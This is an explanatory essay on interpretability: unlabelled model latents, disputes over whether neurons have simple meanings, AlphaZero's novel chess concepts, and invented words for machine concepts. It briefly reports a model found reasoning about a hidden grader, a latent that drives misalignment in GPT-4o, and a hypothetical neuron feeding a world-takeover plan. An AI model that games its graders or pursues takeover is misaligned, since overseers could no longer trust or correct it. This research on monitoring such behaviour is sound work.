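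These results come from early versions of a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 already compares that model with Claude Mythos 5.1, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was released on 9 November. Verbalisers have remained in use since April. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs during the training of Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

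Monitoring that starts from a list of known concepts is unlikely to find a pattern without a name. The Mythos Preview card reports a related problem. Anthropic struggled to trace the changes in the model's behaviour from later training to particular representations, partly because the effects of individual latents also changed during training.

Latent 401, one of the ten on OpenAI's list, is the clearest example of a poorly understood latent. It is among the strongest causes of misalignment in GPT-4o, and the tokens it promotes include "liberated", "rehabilitation" and "otherwise". Its label is "misc. fiction/narration", with the description "mixed-genre textual corpus". Wang and colleagues had shown how the latent could change the model's behaviour, but this label barely indicates what it represents.

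## What if no human concept seems to fit?

Latent 401's vague label, "misc. fiction/narration", may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet, or it may mean that people have no concept for what the latent represents. The latent's examples will be equally puzzling in both cases. Researchers need better tools or a fresh look to find a missed description, but if the concept is new to people, they have to learn it and perhaps name it.

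In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that most neurons that look like jumbles have a fairly simple description, which earlier researchers, himself included, failed to see. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It concerns neurons rather than SAE latents, but researchers could miss a simple description of a latent too.

### The cat-and-car neuron, looked at again

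One neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image model from 2014, fires on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped make it famous as a co-author of *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on circuits in vision models. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes opening the familiar grid of images again and asking what one thing they might all show. He saw almost at once that it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

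The neuron's other responses are better evidence for the V-shape description than the cats and cars, which the description had to fit anyway. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

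Some images would separate the two descriptions more sharply than others:

| New image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cats and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | Active | Inactive |
| Nose of a bullet train | Active | Inactive |
| Cat curled into a ball | Inactive | Active |
| Car seen from the side | Inactive | Active |

The published examples mostly resemble the top two rows and favour the V shape, but the bottom two rows matter just as much. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. If a round cat also activates it, "V shape" is only part of the description.

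Cammarata has counted more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He advises trying to describe a puzzling neuron without listing groups of nouns.

He also retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Under superposition, a model with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things, so he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small models instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds. This is a stronger argument than the V shape, but it still depends on what he counted as interpretable.

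### Offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends during training from what it already detects to something related, and then from there to something else. One neuron began with the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the "iy" and "do it yourself" examples would call them unrelated. Under superposition, they could in fact be unrelated, because a model would combine them only because they rarely occur together.

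Another neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the addresses were in base64, and he found "pr" words when he decoded them. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". This closely resembles the base64 latent that puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they decoded its examples.

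Base64 converts characters in groups of three, so the encoding of the same letters depends on their position in the group, which allows a further check. For example, "pro" becomes "cHJv", while "/pr" becomes "L3By". A neuron that recognises "pr" through the encoding should respond to both and ignore base64 strings that decode to words without "pr", whereas one that had only memorised "cHJ" would respond only to the first.

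Recursive generalisation is a risky explanation because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. For example, "do it yourself" can lead to furniture, and furniture to forests. The explanation therefore needs a record of the neuron during training, showing that the offshoots appeared in that order. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way wherever he has looked, which is better evidence than a chain constructed afterwards.

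### Ninety per cent and two per cent

Cammarata's most quoted result is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take large positive or negative values, and the audit treats each end, or pole, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. News reports compare these figures with those from the 2023 OpenAI project that he started, which found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

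The two numbers measure different things:

| | 2023 project | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Standard | A written explanation predicts the neuron's activity well | The pole has one main job |

Counting whole neurons instead of single poles is enough to make a noticeable difference. If 90 per cent of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated.

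The standard for judging whether an explanation fits probably matters more. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. An auditor can treat the Titanic as the neuron's main concept and the others as related to it. In the 2023 project, the explanation "the Titanic" would have scored lower for every steam engine it failed to predict. The 2023 figure also depended heavily on the minimum score required of an explanation.

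It is fairer to compare results from the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is about ±4 percentage points, too small to explain the rise from 1.7 per cent. But both the tools and the standard changed, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise is due to each. thezvi, who is broadly favourable to the essay, makes the same complaint about the jump to 90 per cent.

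Cammarata does not insist on the number. In a footnote, he says it depends on how far into the weak activations the auditor reads and on what counts as one thing. He had removed the number, but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look mixed to him, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture. He also worries about completeness, because knowing a neuron's main function doesn't guarantee knowing what it does in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that also contributes to a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is active.

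Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a reader can know what every word in a book means and still not follow the argument.

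Research on neurons was already divided before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its feed-forward layers as with SAE latents. In the same month, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, assumed that mixed neurons are widespread and built a system of several AI agents to describe them.

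Some of the disagreement disappears if researchers look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not include the name. "Adds John" is a precise description that could easily have been false, and no list of the neuron's inputs would have led to it. In the paper's sample, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though this measure would miss a neuron whose positive and negative poles had unrelated effects.

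### Keeping a flexible description honest

A description such as "V shape" is useful only if it rules out some cases. As with a latent's label, the researcher should write the description down before seeing new examples and test it on near misses. For the Titanic neuron, these would include passages about other ships.

Researchers should also test the person or model writing the descriptions. They could build fake neurons by taking half of the strongest examples from one real neuron and half from another, chosen at random. A careful describer should usually report two jobs for each fake. If it reported "one main job" for 60 per cent of the fakes, then reporting the same for 90 per cent of real neurons would be much weaker evidence that those neurons have one main job.

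Goodfire has now published some tests of this general kind in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion that the essay promised, which appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results do not replicate the audit of Qwen3-32B. They group a neuron's activity into modes according to which earlier components drive it and which later ones use it. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. They concede that some neurons are mixed, and that the verdict can depend on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare tornado mode, which could be counted as a second job or put down to Colorado's weather.

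AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model received only that description. It had to do three things:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict strong activity token by token, so that the prediction can stand in for the neuron | Repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

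The first result is the weakest. Suppose a neuron is active on one passage in a thousand, and the model is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both active and inactive passages. In a million passages, the model would correctly flag 950 as active and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags would be right. The writing task is harder to pass by luck, but it can't show whether the neuron also responds to something else, because text about Colorado may be enough to produce a record activation.

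Replacing the neuron with predictions is the most convincing of the three tests. A description flexible enough to fit anything would not help predict which tokens matter or how much, so the model's output would stay damaged. The test covers only strong activity, though. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. That figure is an average over text, so it could conceal serious damage on rare inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that people took up interpretability partly to anticipate problems in untested situations, where ordinary text is a poor guide.

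### Concepts that an expert might not recognise

Even a careful researcher can describe a pattern only with concepts they already have. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may use a modest number of simple concepts, not all of which correspond to familiar human ones. The commenter imagines a researcher who never studied much thermodynamics looking at a direction that tracks entropy. The examples would seem to have something in common, but the researcher would struggle to say what, while a physicist would name it immediately.

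Physics has a word for entropy, so this is still a failure to find an existing description. The best evidence that machines can have useful concepts new even to experts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself, so its play did not have to follow human ideas about good moves. It also plays better than any person, so people have a reason to learn from it.

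Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for such concepts without using any human-supplied labels. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it had rejected, and looked for a direction along which the activations for the chosen one scored higher at each step. They concentrated on positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, since the stronger version must have learned something the weaker one had not.

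Many directions found this way could be useless. To filter them, the researchers collected the positions that best illustrated each direction and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on them. They kept a direction only if the earlier version then chose the later version's moves more often in new positions that illustrated it.

They also needed a measure of novelty. They ran AlphaZero on its own games and on games by strong human players, and found the main directions in which its activations varied in each set. For a concept direction $v$, they asked how well the first $k$ of these directions, $u_1, \dots, u_k$, could rebuild it:

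$$E_k = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\, u_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A concept counted as novel if the directions from human games left a larger error than those from AlphaZero's games. Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), human games vary mainly along (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games vary mainly along (0, 1). With one direction from each set, the error is 0.64 for human games and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so the concept counts as novel.

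Passing this test shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play. People may still know the concept, because a plan that every grandmaster knows but rarely risks could also pass.

In the final test, four top grandmasters each tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated several of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, without a name or definition for any concept, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying them, though some improved much more than others.

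The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other positions. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from a general lesson such as "expect a strange move". Schut and colleagues could also explain several of the moves in ordinary chess vocabulary, as unusual combinations of familiar ideas. The study is good evidence that a machine can hold concepts worth teaching to experts, but weaker evidence that existing words can't describe those concepts.

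### New words for machines and people

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing new words for machine concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and treats interpretability as a problem of communication between them. An existing word carries its human meaning, so referring precisely to a machine concept may require a new one. A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. The verbalisers in the previous section, by contrast, have to describe every activation in existing words.

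To teach a model a new word, the researchers add one token to its vocabulary and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding $e$:

$$e^* = \underset{e}{\arg\min}\; E\left[\mathcal{L}(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt containing the new word};\ e)\right]$$

If the word appears in requests whose preferred responses are all long, its embedding comes to mean something like "long" to the model. Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controlled response length and another that made repeated responses more varied.

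Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for flattery, incorrect answers and some more complex concepts, then asked the model what each word meant. For the incorrect-answer word, the model described answers that lacked completeness, coherence or meaning. They checked such definitions by putting them into prompts in place of the new words and measuring whether they had a similar effect. This is a good safeguard against fluent but false explanations, because a definition fails if it doesn't change the model's behaviour in the right way.

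Some definitions passed even though a person would not have accepted them. The model sometimes offered what the researchers call a machine-only synonym, which seemed unrelated to the concept but produced much the same behaviour. One example was "lack", offered for a word that stood for very short answers.

They show that a model can use an ordinary word in a way that people don't, so an automatic label can mislead anyone who takes it at face value. But a short answer is a familiar concept. The researchers chose all of these concepts themselves, and each already had a human description. The experiments therefore show that a new word can be used to control a model, but not that the model has concepts people lack. A more direct test would start with an unlabelled latent, train a new word on text that strongly activates the latent, and test whether people could learn to use the word correctly.

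### An experiment that could tell them apart

People can have a concept without having a single word for it. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of owning a cheap product that works better than the expensive one. English has no word for that feeling, but the description is clear. A pattern should therefore count as fitting no human concept only if no description of reasonable length fits it.

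One way to answer this question is to try teaching people the pattern. One group would get the best available description of it. Another would learn from examples, as the grandmasters did, with each example marked active or inactive and no description given. Both groups would then predict which new texts activate the pattern, including near misses. A third group would study examples with shuffled marks, to show how much people gain from practice alone. A second AI model could learn from the same examples as the people.

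| Who predicts new cases well | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| People with the description, as well as those with examples | An existing human concept fits |
| People with examples, but not those with the description | People can learn the concept, but the description is inadequate |
| Only the second model | A regularity that people could not learn in the time available |
| Nobody | A mixture, noise or too few examples |

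If some concepts have no words, we would expect to see cases in the second row, but a better description could still move a case into the first. Specialists from several fields would have to try describing the pattern before anyone claimed that no words exist for it, since only a physicist would recognise the entropy direction. People who had learned from examples would be especially helpful, because they could discuss what they were looking for. If they agreed on a description, and newcomers who read it then did as well as they did on fresh cases, existing words would be enough to express the concept. If their predictions kept agreeing but none of their descriptions worked, there would be a good case for coining a word.
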